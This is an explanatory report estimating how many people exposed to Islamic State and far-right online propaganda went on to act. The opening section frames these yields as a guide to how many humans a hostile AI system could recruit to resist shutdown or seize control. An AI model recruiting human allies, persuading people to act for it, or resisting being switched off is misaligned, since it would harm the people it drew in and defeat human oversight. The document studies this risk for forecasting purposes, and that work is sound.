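# Conversion yields from mass exposure in online extremist recruitment, and what they imply for recruitment by AI

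## What is a conversion yield, and why ask for one about AI?

Extremist movements have used computer networks to reach sympathisers since the early 1980s. Their propaganda has reached very large audiences, and a very small share of the people who see it go on to fight, carry out attacks or help those who do. The size of that share matters for policing and for moderating online platforms. It also bears on the newer question of how many people would act for an AI system hostile to human interests if it could talk to hundreds of millions of them.

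Writers on AI risk ask this because software needs people to act for it in the physical world. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, imagines a large number of AI systems working together against humanity and considers how they could keep humans from switching them off. He suggests they "might recruit human allies" to rent property and servers for them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a more basic dependence on human industry for energy and hardware, and identifies persuasion and money as ways a rogue AI could influence people. In a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Anna Gausen described an AI system getting a human to do something as a critical juncture in many other risks, including loss of control.

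AI already reaches people on the necessary scale, with hundreds of millions interacting with AI-generated content every day, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report finds good laboratory evidence that AI systems can change beliefs, but much thinner evidence from real-world settings. Experimenters have begun to measure actions too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The AI moved attitudes by 5.9 percentage points more than the canvassers did, and it was also better at getting people to donate real money.

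Making a donation is very different from committing a crime, and no ethics board would approve an experiment in which a chatbot asks people to commit one. Analysts therefore need a reference class, a set of past cases from which to estimate an unfamiliar one. Jihadist and far-right recruitment is an obvious candidate because the messages reached very large audiences, the acts required personal sacrifice and were mostly illegal, and police, courts and researchers counted many of the people who acted. The comparison is imperfect because both movements drew on grievances and communities that existed before the recruiters did, and an AI system may have no such cause to offer.

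### The yield and its steps

The conversion yield is the number of people who act divided by the number exposed, over a stated period and in a stated place:

conversion yield = people who act ÷ people exposed

Exposure here means seeing, hearing or reading propaganda at least once. Even by that definition, exposure is hard to measure. *Research Perspectives on Online Radicalisation* (Meleagrou-Hitchens and Kaderbhai, 2017), a review of ten years of literature, repeats the scholar Cristina Archetti's warning that a message can be available without reaching anyone. Counting uploaded videos therefore doesn't show how many people watched them.

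People drop out at each of several steps between exposure and action. Some of those exposed become interested, some of those come into contact with a recruiter, some of those commit, and some of those act. The yield is the product of these four shares. A recruiter also cares about the share of those who act that the authorities fail to detect. The table follows a hypothetical audience of ten million through the steps, first with round numbers and then with every share halved or doubled.

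| Step | Share continuing from the step before | People left | People left if every share is half as large | People left if every share is twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Interested | 1% | 100,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| In contact | 10% | 10,000 | 2,500 | 40,000 |
| Committed | 10% | 1,000 | 125 | 8,000 |
| Acting | 10% | 100 | about 6 | 1,600 |
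| Undetected | 50% | 50 | 1 or 2 | 1,600 |

In the middle case, 100 people out of ten million act, a yield of ten per million. At worst, an analyst who misjudges each of the five shares by a factor of two, always in the same direction, could put the number of undetected operatives at two or 1,600 instead of 50. Independent errors partly cancel. If each is typically a factor of two, the five combine to a factor of about 2^√5, or a little under five. The true number would then typically be between 11 and 235, which is still a wide range for anyone planning a response.

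Inconsistent definitions can cause larger errors than chance. A loose definition of "interested" raises the first share and lowers the next, but this doesn't distort the overall yield as long as both shares come from the same population. Errors arise when someone multiplies a share from a study with a loose definition by a share from a study with a strict one.

If there are good counts of the people exposed and the people who acted, an analyst can divide the second by the first and ignore the steps in between. Those steps matter when the analyst applies the result to a different recruiter. An AI system could hold a private conversation with every interested person, which no human organisation has the staff to do. That would raise the share of people in contact with a recruiter, but it might not change the share willing to risk prison.

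Lawful politics offers a real example of such losses. *Micromobilization*, a course text on social movements, reports a study by Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema of the Dutch campaign against cruise missiles. Of the people they sampled, 74% opposed the missiles and 4% went to a large demonstration against them. Opponents went only if they had been in contact with the peace movement, thought the demonstration would have some effect, knew others who were going, and were not ill or working that day. In a later study of a petition against the same missiles, 18.2% of those who intended to sign changed their minds within months, and 14.8% of the rest never signed. So about 70 in every 100 intending signers signed, which took only a minute or two, while roughly one opponent in eighteen went to the demonstration, which took a day.

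### Why sympathy is a poor guide to action

The same gap exists in political violence, where it is much wider. McCauley and Moskalenko (2017), in *Understanding Political Radicalization*, describe it with two separate pyramids. At the base of the opinion pyramid are people with no interest in a cause. Above them are sympathisers, then people who justify violence for the cause, and at the top people who feel a personal moral obligation to take up violence. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing to activists, who stay within the law, then radicals, who break it, and finally terrorists, whose illegal acts target civilians.

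Earlier models treated radicalisation as a staircase, with belief on the lower floors and violence at the top. McCauley and Moskalenko reject these models because people can skip levels in either pyramid, and a high place in one does not imply a high place in the other. Polls at the time suggested that at least 5% of Muslims in the United States and Britain thought suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was sometimes or often justified, which projects to about 50,000 adults in each country. There were perhaps hundreds of jihadist actors. From figures like these, they estimate that 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them.

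Some people also join in violence without holding radical ideas, out of love for a friend who is already involved, or for status, revenge or escape from personal problems. And a person can hold extreme opinions for a long time before acting on them. Humam al-Balawi, who bombed a CIA base in Afghanistan, had posted jihadist material online for months but did not act until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan. McCauley and Moskalenko conclude that means and opportunity may explain who acts better than motive does. They concede that the model does not easily fit one kind of lone attacker, the socially connected person whose outrage on behalf of victims seems to lead directly from opinion to violence.

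*QAnon*, a later note by Moskalenko and McCauley (2021), gives numbers for the tops of the two pyramids. About 3% of American Muslims told pollsters that jihad was a personal moral obligation, which the note projects to 75,000 people. Researchers linked fewer than 100 to terrorism between 2016 and 2018. For QAnon, the conspiracy theory that a satanic cabal controls governments, the note compares 36 million American adults who accepted its central belief with 56 followers who had committed an ideologically motivated crime by late February 2021.

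These figures are rough. Three per cent of the 2.15 million adults in the calculation is about 65,000, not 75,000, and one poll behind the 3% had 211 respondents, so the estimate rests on the answers of about six people. The QAnon count dates from seven weeks after the riot at the US Capitol, when prosecutors were still bringing cases. Taken at face value, the figures imply that about one in 650 of the first group acted and about one in 640,000 of the second. Much of that thousandfold difference probably comes from the survey questions, because agreeing with a strange claim about elites is a far weaker commitment than feeling a duty to fight. Neither ratio is a conversion yield, because both count only believers in the denominator, and nobody knows how many people saw the material without believing it.

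A 2022 systematic review by Michael Wolfowicz and colleagues, *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes*, uses the distinction between the pyramids to separate studies of attitudes from studies of behaviour. The two outcomes are usually called cognitive radicalisation (coming to justify political violence) and behavioural radicalisation (taking part in it). A conversion yield measures only behavioural radicalisation, so researchers cannot calculate one from a study showing that propaganda shifts opinions.

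### Observed and attributable yield

Some of the people who see propaganda and then act would have acted anyway, and the observed yield includes them. The attributable yield is the share of exposed people who act minus the share of that same group who would have acted without the exposure. If 70 of the 100 people who act in the invented example would have done so anyway, the observed yield is ten per million and the attributable yield is three per million.

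Nobody can observe what the same people would have done without exposure, and self-selection makes guessing risky. People already inclined to a cause look for its material, so exposure and action can go together without one causing the other. A randomised experiment avoids this problem by assigning people to receive the message or not by chance. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two such experiments with 14,779 British adults. Some talked with an AI model that tried to persuade them to sign a real petition, while a control group talked with one about something neutral. The persuasive conversations averaged seven minutes and raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. These increases are attributable yields because the control group shows how many people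 would have signed anyway, but signing a petition takes very little effort.

The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. This fits the two pyramids, but the comparison covered only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, so it could have missed a moderate correlation. The effect on signing was also concentrated among people who already supported the petition. A supporter who would not have signed without the conversation still counts towards the attributable yield. Similarly, evidence that a terrorist recruit was already sympathetic does not prove that propaganda made no difference.

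Applying the percentages to anything dangerous would be a mistake, because Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants to talk to the AI. They suggest that outside a survey, the main obstacle may be getting people to engage at all.

Which yield to use depends on the decision. A government deciding whether to remove propaganda needs the attributable yield, since removal can prevent only the acts that would not have happened without the propaganda. Choosing a yield to forecast AI recruitment is harder, because Islamic State's observed yield came partly from people who already wanted to fight in Syria. An AI system has no comparable group of volunteers unless its aims match an existing cause.

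### The movements, the platforms and the acts

Islamic State (IS), the jihadist group also called ISIS, ISIL or Daesh, grew out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq. It declared a caliphate across parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014 and lost the last of that territory in 2019. Its attention to media had a basis in jihadist doctrine. Meleagrou-Hitchens and Kaderbhai cite a 2004 strategy text by Abu Bakr Naji, an important influence on the group, which urged jihadists to build their own media.

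The far right got online earlier and never had a comparable central organisation. American neo-Nazis saw the potential of computer networks by 1983, and in 1998 the white supremacist David Duke wrote that the internet would help spread "White awareness" worldwide. Stormfront, a white-nationalist discussion forum, dates from the 1990s. The chan boards, where users post anonymously, came later, as did Terrorgram, a loose network of neo-Nazi Telegram channels that encouraged attacks.

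Telegram, a messaging app launched in 2013, matters to both movements because a reader can go from exposure to contact without leaving the app. Its public channels let one operator broadcast to any number of subscribers, and it also has group chats and private messages.

What counts as acting depends on the recruiter. IS wanted Westerners to live or fight in its territory, so the fullest records are of travel, and many counts of "foreign fighters" include women and children who did not fight. IS also called for attacks in the West. The far right held no territory to travel to, so the outcome to count is attacks. Some more recent recruiters pay people to act. European governments have accused Russian intelligence services of using Telegram to hire strangers for arson and vandalism. Some who take these jobs do not know whom they are working for, but they are still operatives, meaning people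 who knowingly or unknowingly carry out a real-world task for a recruiter. Money can move them up the action pyramid without moving them up the opinion pyramid.

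## How many people saw extremist propaganda online?

Police and courts keep records of people who commit extremist crimes, but no one records who has seen the propaganda, so researchers have to estimate the audience. They can count the accounts that spread the material and those accounts' followers, count views, or survey the public.

Follower counts cover users worldwide, and anyone can collect them on some platforms. But one person can follow hundreds of accounts or run several, and a follower may never open the app. Follower counts also leave out people who follow none of the accounts but see a message when someone else shares it.

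View counts record plays, and one person can play a video many times. Platforms also differ in how many seconds of playback they count as a view. When people upload new copies of a video, as they did with the livestream of the 2019 Christchurch mosque attack, each copy's view count leaves out plays of the others.

Surveys can estimate how many people in a single country saw propaganda, which is the kind of count a conversion yield needs. But they depend on memory, honesty and wording, and they work badly for rare behaviour. Suppose that 5,000 of Britain's roughly 50 million adults watched Islamic State recruitment films avidly. A poll of 2,000 adults would include 0.2 of them on average, so about four polls in five would include none. Careless answers can also make rare behaviour look more common than it is. If 2% of respondents tick boxes at random and half of those land on "yes", they add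 one percentage point to the result, which hardly matters when the true share is 50% but doubles a true share of 1%.

### The Twitter census

In the autumn of 2014, the extremism analyst J.M. Berger and the data scientist Jonathon Morgan tried to count the accounts that supported IS on Twitter (now X). *The ISIS Twitter Census* (Berger and Morgan, 2015) describes their method in enough detail for readers to check most of the arithmetic.

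They started from a list of about 4,700 accounts that Berger had built up during 2014, partly by reading the users' tweets almost daily. From it they chose 454 recently active "seed" accounts that each followed no more than 500 others, because supporters who follow few accounts tend to follow mostly other supporters. They then collected all 49,379 accounts that the seeds followed. They did not collect the seeds' own followers, because journalists, researchers, spies and rival jihadists also follow IS supporters, who seldom follow them back.

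After removing accounts run mainly by software and accounts with more than 50,000 followers, they had 43,538 left. Coders read a random sample of 1,000 accounts from a slightly earlier version of this set and judged 65% to be clear supporters, 5% ambiguous and 30% something else. To rank all the others, Berger and Morgan gave each account a score:

score = (accounts followed inside the network + 8 × followers inside + 16 × clique measure + 4 × mentions received) × (followers inside ÷ followers outside)

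The clique measure was higher for users whose largest clique, a group in which every member follows every other, had many connections to the rest of the network. The mentions were mostly tweets recommending accounts to follow. Checks by hand showed that about 93% of the 20,000 highest-scoring accounts belonged to supporters, compared with about half of the remaining 23,538. That comes to roughly 30,400 supporters (18,600 plus 11,800), close to the minimum of 30,000 that Berger and Morgan adopted.

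The accounts in this network followed another 1.9 million accounts. Scoring them all would have taken months or years because Twitter limited data collection, so Berger and Morgan trained a machine-learning model on accounts they had already classified. It was 80% accurate in testing and suggested 65,000 to 95,000 further supporters, a figure they rejected as too high. Most of the accounts used to train the model were supporters, but supporters made up under 5% of the 1.9 million even by the most generous estimate. When the base rate (the share of supporters in the population) is this low, false alarms can outnumber correct identifications. A model that wrongly flags only 3% of 1.9 million non-supporters produces 57,000 false positives. Berger and Morgan sorted the most likely candidates again by how many of their followers were in the network, and settled on at least 16,000.

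Adding 30,000 and 16,000 gives the census's main result, at least 46,000 supporter accounts. The upper bound is less certain, at about 70,000 in the paper's summary and 90,000 in its main text. Berger and Morgan thought the true number was nearer the bottom of the range. The estimate covers roughly eight weeks, and the accounts were not all active at once. Some users whom Twitter suspended came back under new names, so there were fewer people than accounts.

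### Why 46 million links are not 46 million people

Supporter accounts had an average of 1,004 followers each, and 46,000 × 1,004 is about 46 million. It is tempting to read that as the audience, but it would have been 16% of Twitter's 284 million monthly users, for a network that Berger and Morgan call an "insignificant speck" on the platform. The 46 million are links, each consisting of one account following another. If the same 1,000 people follow 100 accounts, there are 100,000 links and still only 1,000 people. To get from links to people, an analyst has to know how many supporter accounts the average follower follows:

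followers = follower links ÷ average number of supporter accounts that each one follows

About 44% of the followers were also accounts in the census. Excluding them cuts the number of follower links from 46 million to 26 million. If the average outsider followed two supporter accounts, those 26 million links came from 13 million accounts. An average of ten would mean 2.6 million accounts, and an average of 50 would mean about half a million. Berger and Morgan did not measure this average for outsiders. Overlap inside the network was high, since the typical supporter followed 418 accounts and two-thirds of these were also in the census.

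Even the number of links is uncertain. The average of 1,004 comes from the 20,000 highest-scoring accounts, and nobody checked whether the other 26,000 had as many followers. A few large accounts also raise the average. The median was 177, and the 4% of accounts with more than 5,000 followers had at least a fifth of all links. Accounts with followers inside the network also scored higher, so the 44% is probably too high for supporters in general.

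Some of the activity was fake. Software sent perhaps a fifth or more of the tweets in the sample, and one fake account instantly gained almost 100,000 followers. The link that supporters tweeted most often led to a website whose name suggested a service for generating retweets. Anyone who measured the audience by shares or clicks would have counted some software as people.

The census also provides little information about Britain or the United States. Three-quarters of the supporters used Twitter in Arabic and almost one in five used it in English. Only 292 of the 20,000 accounts revealed their location. Most of these were in the Middle East, one was in the United Kingdom and none were in the United States. Calculating a yield for a Western country requires an estimate of how many people there saw the propaganda, and surveys are the only usable evidence of that.

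### What people told pollsters

In August 2014 IS posted a video of the murder of the American journalist James Foley. Three days later the polling company YouGov (2014) reported that 83% of Britons had heard about the video, 40% had seen a photograph from it, a quarter had seen or heard an extract, and 2% had watched the whole video. The Metropolitan Police had warned that watching it might be a terrorism offence, which gave viewers a reason to deny it. The poll was also too early to count anyone who watched later, or who watched only the four further videos of murdered hostages that IS released by mid-November.

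On 18 and 19 November, after the last of those, the news site HuffPost and YouGov polled 1,000 American adults. Nine per cent said they had watched one of the beheadings, and 23% said they had watched only parts of the videos that did not include the killing. YouGov selected the respondents from a panel of volunteers to match the adult population in age, education and other characteristics.

*Who views graphic media and why?* (Redmond, 2017), a thesis at the University of California, Irvine, has the most careful sample. It surveyed 3,341 American adults from a panel that a research company had recruited by sampling postal addresses, so people could not sign themselves up. Between April and June 2015, they answered the question "Did you watch one (or more) of the ISIS beheading videos?" Five per cent said they had watched all of a video, and 20% said they had watched part of one.

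Accounts of this result differ. UC Irvine's *People who watch beheading videos are motivated by fear of terrorism* (2019), the press release for the published version, states that about one in five adults had watched "at least part" of a video, which appears to leave out the 5% who watched to the end. Young (2019), in *A new study has investigated who watched the ISIS beheading videos*, adds the two shares together. So do the researchers in the Global Coalition Against Daesh's *Why do we watch Daesh beheadings?*, writing that one in four Americans watched at least part, a figure the thesis supports.

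Chance alone cannot explain why HuffPost found 9% and Redmond 5%, because the ranges allowed by their margins of error (about 7% to 11% and about 4% to 6%) don't overlap. Wording probably explains some of the gap, because someone who skipped to the killing then closed the video would have answered "yes" to HuffPost and "part of it" to Redmond. Opt-in panels may also attract more careless respondents, and some people may have forgotten watching the video by the following spring.

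"Part of it" is a loose category. When Redmond asked people to explain their answers, many described only the portion that television news had broadcast. The 20% therefore includes both people who found the video online and turned it off in disgust and people who saw a few edited seconds on the evening news.

Cottee and Cunliffe (2018), in *Watching ISIS*, found a far higher share. Of roughly 3,000 people who took their online survey between September 2016 and March 2017, 57% had seen an IS video, not counting clips in the news. Nearly half of those had seen more than ten. The sample explains much of the difference. Invitations went out through university lecturers, some of whom taught courses on terrorism, and through gaming sites and sections of Reddit that were restricted to adults. The survey involved watching IS clips, which would have put off people who avoid them. Cottee and Cunliffe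 acknowledge that the figure may reflect the quirks of their sample, and it can't be generalized to all young adults.

The researchers struggled to find Muslim respondents, which suggests a bias in the opposite direction. One Muslim organisation told them that its members would probably not take part because they feared how it would look if the police examined their devices. Only 135 respondents identified as Muslim. IS aimed its recruitment at young Western Muslims, so the people it most wanted to reach had the strongest reasons to avoid a survey or answer falsely.

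### How looser definitions raise the figure

Recent surveys of young people and video-game players often report that half or more have come across extremist content. *Gaming The System* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2023), an often-cited New York University report, surveyed 1,128 gamers in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and South Korea. According to Vice, 51% of them had encountered some form of extremist statement or narrative in multiplayer games.

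Kowert, Kilmer and Newhouse (2024), in *Taking it to the extreme*, asked 361 adult gamers in the United States and Britain about six kinds of content, which included racism and misogyny as well as white nationalism and Islamism. They defined misogyny to include contempt for women and social exclusion, so an insult from a stranger during a match could qualify. *Hate speech and hate-based harassment in online games* cites much lower figures from the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that monitors antisemitism and extremism, which asked specifically about white-supremacist ideology. Kowert, Lakhani and Steinkuehler (2026), in *Extremism in games*, summarise a survey that asked players aged 13 to 25 more broadly about hate speech of any kind.

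| What counted as exposure | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| White-supremacist ideology in online games | Players aged 13 to 17 | 9% |
| White-supremacist ideology in online games | Adult players | 15% |
| Islamism, ever witnessed while gaming | 361 adult gamers | 25% |
| Any extremist statement or narrative in multiplayer games | 1,128 gamers in five countries | 51% |
| White nationalism, ever witnessed while gaming | 361 adult gamers | 62% |
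| Hate speech online | Players aged 13 to 25 | 85% |
| Any of six categories, including racism and misogyny | 361 adult gamers | 86% |

The definition does not explain all of the variation. White supremacy and white nationalism are nearly the same, yet the adult shares are 15% for the first and 62% for the second. The 361 gamers were an unusual group, a fifth of whom identified as non-binary or questioning their gender, and their answers covered all their years of gaming.

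None of these figures can be the denominator of a conversion yield for IS or for an organised far-right movement, because most of the people in the table encountered other players' opinions and abuse, which no organisation had produced to recruit them. Such figures are easy to misuse out of context. *Misogyny incubators*, a 2025 paper on sexism in gaming, mentions in one sentence that 3.2 billion people play video games and that most online gamers report exposure to extremist content. A reader who multiplied the two would get more than 1.6 billion people exposed, and any count of attackers divided by that number would look negligible.

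### Why most viewers were not potential recruits

IS made the hostage videos mainly to frighten its enemies. *Intersubject correlations in reward and mentalizing brain circuits separately predict persuasiveness* describes other films that IS made to attract Westerners, in English and other European languages and with fighters from Europe and North America. Cottee and Cunliffe cite a study by the analyst Charlie Winter, who found that IS devoted far more attention in its output to depicting life in its territory as a utopia than to brutality.

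The Americans who watched the beheadings were also unlikely recruits. Redmond found that men, older people, the unemployed, heavy television viewers and people who had experienced violence were more likely to have watched. So were people who had been worried about terrorism more than a year earlier. Most viewers gave curiosity or a wish for information as a reason for watching.

People can want to watch extremist propaganda without sympathising with those who made it. In Cottee and Cunliffe's sample, 93% had a negative view of IS and only 34 people had a positive one. Yet after watching a clip that stopped just before a mass execution, a third of those who answered said they would like to see more of it.

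The hostage videos also appear to have turned the public further against the group. ComRes' *ITV News Index* (2014), a poll of 2,062 British adults taken within a week of the Foley video, found that opinion had hardened against IS. In the United States, The Washington Times (2014) reported 61% support for military action, and the pollsters credited the videos of two murdered journalists with persuading a war-weary country.

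The number of people who watched a beheading is a flawed measure of IS's audience because it includes millions who were never going to join and leaves out anyone who read the group's magazines or watched its recruitment films but avoided the videos of killings. None of the representative surveys included questions about the magazines or recruitment films.

Whether to count hostile viewers in the denominator depends on what the yield is used for. A measure of how well IS persuaded its intended audience should exclude them. An estimate of recruitment by AI should probably include them, because an AI system talking to the general public would also reach mostly people with no interest in its cause.

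### Audience ranges for Britain and the United States

The surveys support three audience figures for each country, based on about 50 million adults in Britain and 245 million in the United States.

| Estimate | What it counts | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Watched a whole hostage video (2% in Britain, 5% in the United States) | 1 million | 12 million |
| Middle | Watched a killing (9%) | 4.5 million | 22 million |
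| High | Saw at least part of a video (25%) | 12.5 million | 61 million |

The middle figure for Britain is the weakest. It uses the American 9% from HuffPost because YouGov did not ask Britons whether they had watched the killing itself. Using the American figure is defensible because about 25% of people in each country saw at least part of a video. But the British share who watched a whole video was less than half the American share, and it is hard to tell how much of that difference arose because YouGov asked after only three days.

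The high figure comes closest to counting everyone exposed, though it includes people who saw only what news editors selected. It could be as high as 78 million Americans, because HuffPost's 9% and 23% add up to 32% if no one gave both answers. The share of Britons who had seen a photograph, 40%, is a poorer basis for an estimate because a still picture in a newspaper carries almost none of the group's message.

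All the figures leave out people under 18 and cover a short period. The low and high British figures cover the first days after the Foley video, and the American ones run to June 2015 at the latest. Westerners were already leaving for Syria before any of these videos appeared, so a yield calculated by dividing the total number who left by this audience includes some people who left before they could have seen the videos.

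The yield depends heavily on which audience figure is used. If 100 people in Britain acted, the yield would be 100 per million with the low figure, about 22 with the middle one and eight with the high one.

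## How many Westerners joined Islamic State, and what yield does that give?

Estimates of how many Western Europeans joined IS or a similar group in Syria and Iraq run from about 4,000 to about 6,000. Researchers have named 64 people from the United States who arrived, out of perhaps 300 who arrived or tried to. The estimates differ mainly because they include different kinds of people.

In January 2015 Peter Neumann, director of the International Centre for the Study of Radicalisation (ICSR) in London, put the Western European total at almost 4,000, nearly double the centre's figure from December 2013. The total covered 14 countries and included everyone who had gone to join any Sunni militant group since the war began, even those who had since died or left. ICSR gave many countries a range, such as 500 to 600 for the United Kingdom. The country figures add up to between 3,500 and 3,950,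 so "almost 4,000" is best read as a maximum.

*The Foreign Fighters Phenomenon in the European Union* (Boutin, Chauzal and colleagues, 2016) is based on a questionnaire sent to EU governments. Twenty-three governments reported a total of 3,710 fighters, and public sources brought the EU total to between 3,922 and 4,294. The governments did not share a definition of a foreign fighter, and some included people involved in terrorism more generally. The same person could also be counted twice, for example as a traveller and as a returnee.

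Cook and Vale (2018), in *From Daesh to 'Diaspora'*, put the number of people who joined from Western Europe at 5,904, about 50% more than Neumann's figure. They tried to exclude people who had joined other armed groups, which should have lowered their figure, but some governments did not separate the groups. Their sources ran to June 2018, so they included later departures. They also set out to include women and minors, and found up to 1,023 women and 1,502 minors from Western Europe. People with two nationalities may appear in two countries' figures.

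Subtracting the minors leaves about 4,400 adults, close to the upper figure from Boutin and colleagues. But the subtraction is unreliable because some governments seem to have already left children out of their totals. For the Netherlands, subtracting 80 women and 175 minors from a total of 300 would leave only 45 men.

Many of the minors never travelled to IS territory because they were born there. Cook and Vale found records of at least 730 such births to foreign parents, but later data showed that this figure was far too low. By July 2019, among minors from the ten countries with the best information, 44% to 60% had been born in IS territory. The worldwide count of foreigners with IS had by then risen from 41,490 to as many as 52,808, partly because more governments had published figures. A conversion yield should exclude children born in IS territory and small children whose parents took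 them there, because neither group responded to propaganda.

The correction for Britain is small, because only 50 of the 850 people in Cook and Vale's total are minors. The total also includes 145 women, who belong in the yield unless someone forced them to go. In February 2019 British ministers told Parliament that 900 people had gone to join any terrorist organisation in Syria or Iraq.

Counting all jihadist groups instead of IS alone also makes a modest difference, probably overstating recruitment by IS by about a fifth. *ISIS in the West* (Bergen, Schuster and Sterman, 2015), a report from the think tank New America, drew on news reports about 474 Western fighters. Of these, 10% had joined al-Qaeda's Syrian branch and 6% had joined smaller groups. In a separate American list, described below, 17% joined groups other than IS.

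### Americans who arrived, tried or faced charges

*The Travelers*, a study by George Washington University's Program on Extremism, estimates that 300 Americans tried to join IS and similar groups, including those who succeeded (reported in WCBU, 2018). It identifies 64 people who reached Syria or Iraq from 2011 onwards, 53 of whom joined IS.

The count of 64 is a minimum. The researchers used court files, social media accounts and interviews, and included only adults whose legal names they could establish. They left out at least ten people known in jihadist material as "al-Amriki" (the American), because some might have had no connection to the United States and others might already have been counted under their real names.

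The same study found that police had arrested at least 50 Americans for trying to join IS abroad and at least 30 more for trying to join other jihadist groups. If the FBI's estimate of 300 includes all 80, no more than 220 Americans arrived. Cook and Vale reduced that estimate by only 28 to account for people the authorities had stopped, so their figure of 272 for the United States is probably too high.

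New America's sample suggests that even fewer reached Syria. Of the 83 Americans in it, 23 arrived and 60 were arrested before they could get there. The sample probably exaggerates the failure rate, because people who left quietly are less likely to appear in court records than people who were arrested.

The yield should include people who tried to join IS and failed if it measures persuasion, but not if it measures how many operatives IS obtained. A man arrested at the airport on his way to Syria has responded to the recruiter as fully as one who boards the plane, but IS gained nothing from him.

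Criminal charges provide a third count. The Program on Extremism's *GW Extremism Tracker* (2023) listed 247 people charged in the United States with offences related to IS since March 2014, of whom 213 had pleaded guilty or lost at trial. Hughes, Carmichael and colleagues (2025) counted 261 charged and at least 205 convicted. The total number of convictions does not normally fall over time, so the two counts must rest on different criteria or different information about how cases ended.

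These totals do not measure the number of recruits, because they mix people accused of travelling with people accused of plotting attacks at home, and they leave out travellers who never faced a court. Of the 64 Americans on the list of arrivals, researchers believe 22 died in Syria, and 28 were at large or untraceable. The charges do not always mention terrorism, because prosecutors in IS cases have also used laws on firearms, threats and the destruction of records, according to NCITE (2025), a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska Omaha.

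### Dividing the counts by the audience

The table uses Cook and Vale's figure of 850 for Britain. For the United States, it uses both the 64 named arrivals and the 300 people who arrived or tried to. The total population is about 65 million for Britain and 320 million for the United States. Britain had about 2.8 million Muslims at its 2011 census. The American census does not ask about religion, but the United States probably had about 3.3 million Muslims in 2015. The last three rows use the survey estimates of how many adults saw IS's hostage videos. All results are in people per million.

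| Denominator | Britain: 850 joined | United States: 64 arrived | United States: 300 arrived or tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total population | 850 ÷ 65 million = 13 | 64 ÷ 320 million = 0.2 | 300 ÷ 320 million = 0.9 |
| Muslim population | 850 ÷ 2.8 million = 304 | 64 ÷ 3.3 million = 19 | 300 ÷ 3.3 million = 91 |
| Watched a whole hostage video | 850 ÷ 1 million = 850 | 64 ÷ 12 million = 5 | 300 ÷ 12 million = 25 |
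| Watched a killing | 850 ÷ 4.5 million = 189 | 64 ÷ 22 million = 3 | 300 ÷ 22 million = 14 |
| Saw at least part of a video | 850 ÷ 12.5 million = 68 | 64 ÷ 61 million = 1 | 300 ÷ 61 million = 5 |

The British yield ranges from 13 to 850 per million, almost entirely because the denominator varies. The largest denominator is 65 times the smallest, while estimates of how many Britons went have ranged only from 500 to 900. In the United States the numerator is uncertain as well, and the yield ranges from 0.2 to 91 per million, a factor of about 450.

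None of these rows gives the yield among the people IS most wanted to reach, because nobody knows how many Western Muslims saw its propaganda. If a quarter of British Muslims saw at least part of a hostage video, the same share as the general public, that would be 700,000 people, and 850 travellers would be a yield of about 1,200 per million. If only 2% watched a whole video, that would be 56,000 people and a yield of about 15,000 per million, or 1.5%. Either estimate could be badly wrong, since Muslims may have watched more or less than other people. But the same 850 travellers could be reported as one person in 76,000 or one in 66, depending on which group they are divided by.

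Total population is the safest denominator when a forecaster knows little about who will see a message, because governments count it well and the forecaster doesn't have to define exposure. But it doesn't show how narrowly IS aimed its recruitment. A yield of 13 per million could come from a message that reached everyone, or from one that reached very few people but led many of them to act.

To compare places, researchers often divide by the Muslim population instead. The Program on Extremism calculated rates for American states both ways, per 100,000 residents and per 1,000 Muslims. Comparing the two rates shows whether a state sent many travellers because it had many Muslims or for some other reason. But knowing that someone is Muslim barely helps predict whether they will join, since even at Britain's rate of 304 per million, 99.97% of Muslims did not go. Converts also made up between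 6% and 23% of the fighters in the EU countries with more than five fighters.

Only the exposure rows fit the definition of a conversion yield, but they rest on the weakest data, the audience figures for the hostage videos. Those videos were not recruitment films, and some of the 850 left too early to have seen them. For an AI system in contact with the general public, the best starting points are probably the first and last rows, which include indifferent and hostile people. Those rows give 13 and 68 per million in Britain and between 0.2 and 5 per million in the United States.

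Counting only arrivals, Britain's yield per head of population is about 20 to 65 times the American one. Bergen and colleagues attribute part of the difference to Europe's more developed jihadist networks. Applying the British yield to the United States would have overestimated recruitment there by more than a factor of ten, even though both are rich, English-speaking countries exposed to the same propaganda.

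### Why joining was unusually easy from 2013 to 2015

The figures also come from a period that favored recruiters. When IS declared its caliphate in June 2014, it told Muslims everywhere that they had a religious duty to move there if they could. Cook and Vale note that it asked specifically for judges, doctors, engineers and administrators. Recruits could therefore think of joining as emigrating, and could bring their families, which few violent movements have been able to offer.

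Getting to Islamic State territory was fairly simple. In New America's sample, all but one of the 202 fighters whose route was known went through Turkey, which Europeans could reach on an ordinary holiday flight. Vidino and Marone (2022), in *Jihadist Attacks in the West*, add that Syria had great symbolic importance and that the Assad government's killing of civilians gave jihadists an enemy who was easy to hate. Social media companies were also poorly prepared to moderate extremist material.

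The legal risks were low in much of Europe. Boutin and colleagues found that only nine of the 26 EU countries they examined had made the journey itself a crime. Until late 2015, most governments let would-be fighters leave, hoping they would not come back. The Paris attacks that November ended this approach, since at least seven of the attackers had reportedly fought for IS. Americans faced a greater risk of arrest before leaving, judging by the 80 known cases.

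Joining was easy but dangerous. Almost half of the men in New America's sample were dead by November 2015. The yields count only people who took this risk, so they may underestimate how many would do something less dangerous for the same cause.

The flow of foreign recruits from all countries into Syria and Iraq fell quickly when conditions changed, from about 2,000 a month at the peak in 2014 to about 500 a month in 2016 and under a dozen by 2020. The 2014 figure cannot be an average for the year, because twelve months at that rate would exceed the 20,730 people Neumann counted for the whole war up to then. Cook and Vale give 50 a month for 2016, but their figure comes from a newspaper article published that September, and the higher one seems to date from the spring, so both may be right.

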